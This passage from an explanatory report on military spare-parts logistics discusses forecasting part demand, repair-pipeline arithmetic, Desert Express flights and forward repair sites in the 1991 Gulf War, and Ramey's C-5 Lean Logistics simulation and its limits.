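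A planner filling a spares kit can't decline to forecast, because the kit has to contain some number of pumps. The planner can instead allow for several possible failure rates, as in the table's middle column, and give the whole range to the people who approve the kit.

Retraining on a fixed schedule, such as every month, removes the need to decide whether each alarm is real. Slow updating can make forecasts lag behind demand, as the B-1's landing wheel shows. Demand for the wheel was close to zero until mid-2015, jumped to 64 and 111 in the last two quarters of that year, and averaged 68 a quarter in 2016. At the end of 2015, the average of the previous four quarters was 46, closer to 2016 demand than the eight-quarter average of 24. Across all 40 parts, though, the shorter average was only slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.25 against 1.27, because it also reacts more strongly to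 chance. A sensible precaution is to run the old model alongside the new one and switch only if the new one does better on the latest month, at least for parts with enough failures to compare the two.

### Fast repair and transport instead of better forecasts

Pyles and Shulman argue for spending less effort on predicting which parts will fail and more on responding quickly when they do. A spare pump is useful only if a pump fails, but a technician who can repair several kinds of component, or a cargo flight that can deliver them, is useful whichever one breaks.

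Speed also reduces the harm from a wrong forecast. The average number of parts in transit or under repair is

*parts tied up = failures per day × days to repair and return each part*

When pumps are repaired and returned faster, the same forecast error causes a smaller shortage. If a fleet has 0.2 pump failures a day and each pump takes 60 days to come back, 12 pumps are tied up at any time. If a war doubles the failure rate, the fleet eventually needs 12 more. With a 10-day turnaround, only 2 pumps are tied up, and doubling the rate requires only 2 more.

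In 1990, the Air Force began with the opposite approach. Units arrived with full kits, and from mid-September planners pushed extra stock to the Gulf based on their own predictions. Depots worked overtime to refill kits with some 90,000 parts and then produced about 60,000 parts a month. All cargo for the Gulf had the highest priority, so parts that would have returned an aircraft to service waited at airports behind parts that no unit had requested. A large share of the extra stock was still on the shelf when the war ended.

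On October 30, 1990, the military began Desert Express, a daily C-141 cargo flight from Charleston, South Carolina, to Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Each service had a limited share of the space and reserved it for parts that units urgently needed. The time from request to delivery fell from 10 days to 4. Smaller aircraft on the "Camel routes" carried the parts to individual bases. Staff at a support center in Virginia could see what each deployed unit had in stock and arrange for one unit to send a part to another.

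The Air Force also set up repair sites closer to the war than its depots in the United States. Rhein-Main Air Base in Germany repaired engines, propellers and electronics for C-130 transports. Other bases in Germany repaired fighter engines, Lakenheath in England handled F-111F engines and electronics, and another site operated on Guam. Most deployed fighter types never had more than 10 percent of their aircraft grounded for lack of parts, although the planning rules for spares kits allowed up to 25 percent after 30 days of war.

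A later simulation in *Lean Logistics* (Ramey, 1999) supports the general idea. It modeled the C-5 cargo fleet with transport times cut from about 17 days to one or two, and depot repair times cut from an average of 54 days to about 7. The fleet performed as well as before or better with one-sixth as many spare parts, worth one-third as much. The faster system also worked better when demand varied more than expected and when the fleet had to support a major operation. Ramey estimates eventual savings of up to $32 million a year.

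### What else kept aircraft flying in 1991

The Gulf War does not show how much of this success came from speed. Few deployed aircraft were grounded for lack of parts even before Desert Express began, although they were also flying less then. Some A-10 kits were 85 percent full at the start of the war and 75 percent full at the end, so those units had used little of their stock. There was also no similar force without the daily flights to compare it with.

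Units at home also supplied many of the parts by stripping their own aircraft. Crews working on the F-15Es left at home were soon taking more than one part from another aircraft per sortie. The share of F-111Fs at home that were grounded for lack of parts quadrupled in February. Almost all F-15Es, F-111Fs and F-117As had gone to the Gulf, so few remained to strip. Pyles and Shulman acknowledge that the supply problems of small fleets were never fully solved. A force fighting two wars at once, or keeping units ready for a second one, could not take parts from its other units so freely.

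Faster transport also does little if repair is the bottleneck, as it was for the jamming pods. Spare repair capacity has to exist before the war, though it looks wasteful in peacetime. Planners still need to forecast total repair demand to decide how much capacity to buy. The total is easier to forecast than demand for each part, because chance variations partly cancel when technicians handle many kinds of component. But the total still doubles if a war doubles the failure rate of every component.

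The C-5 simulation is limited because it used peacetime flying programs and because more than 60 percent of the fleet's activity was at stops away from home, where Ramey found little room for improvement. Ramey warns against applying the results directly to other aircraft. Cutting stock before the faster repair system works would make performance worse.

The most serious objection is that an enemy may attack the supply route. Saudi Arabia had excellent ports, airfields and roads, a modern telephone network and a commercial trucking industry, and Iraq did little to disrupt them. Pyles and Shulman warn that it would be foolish to expect the same in a later war. Ramey simulated a halt to transport within the United States and found that the faster system was affected no more than the existing one and recovered sooner, but the simulation did not cover attacks on overseas bases or on the aircraft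 that supply them. A unit that receives urgent parts within four days can manage with a small kit. If missiles close its airfield for a month, it has only the parts in that kit, which were chosen using the prewar forecast.
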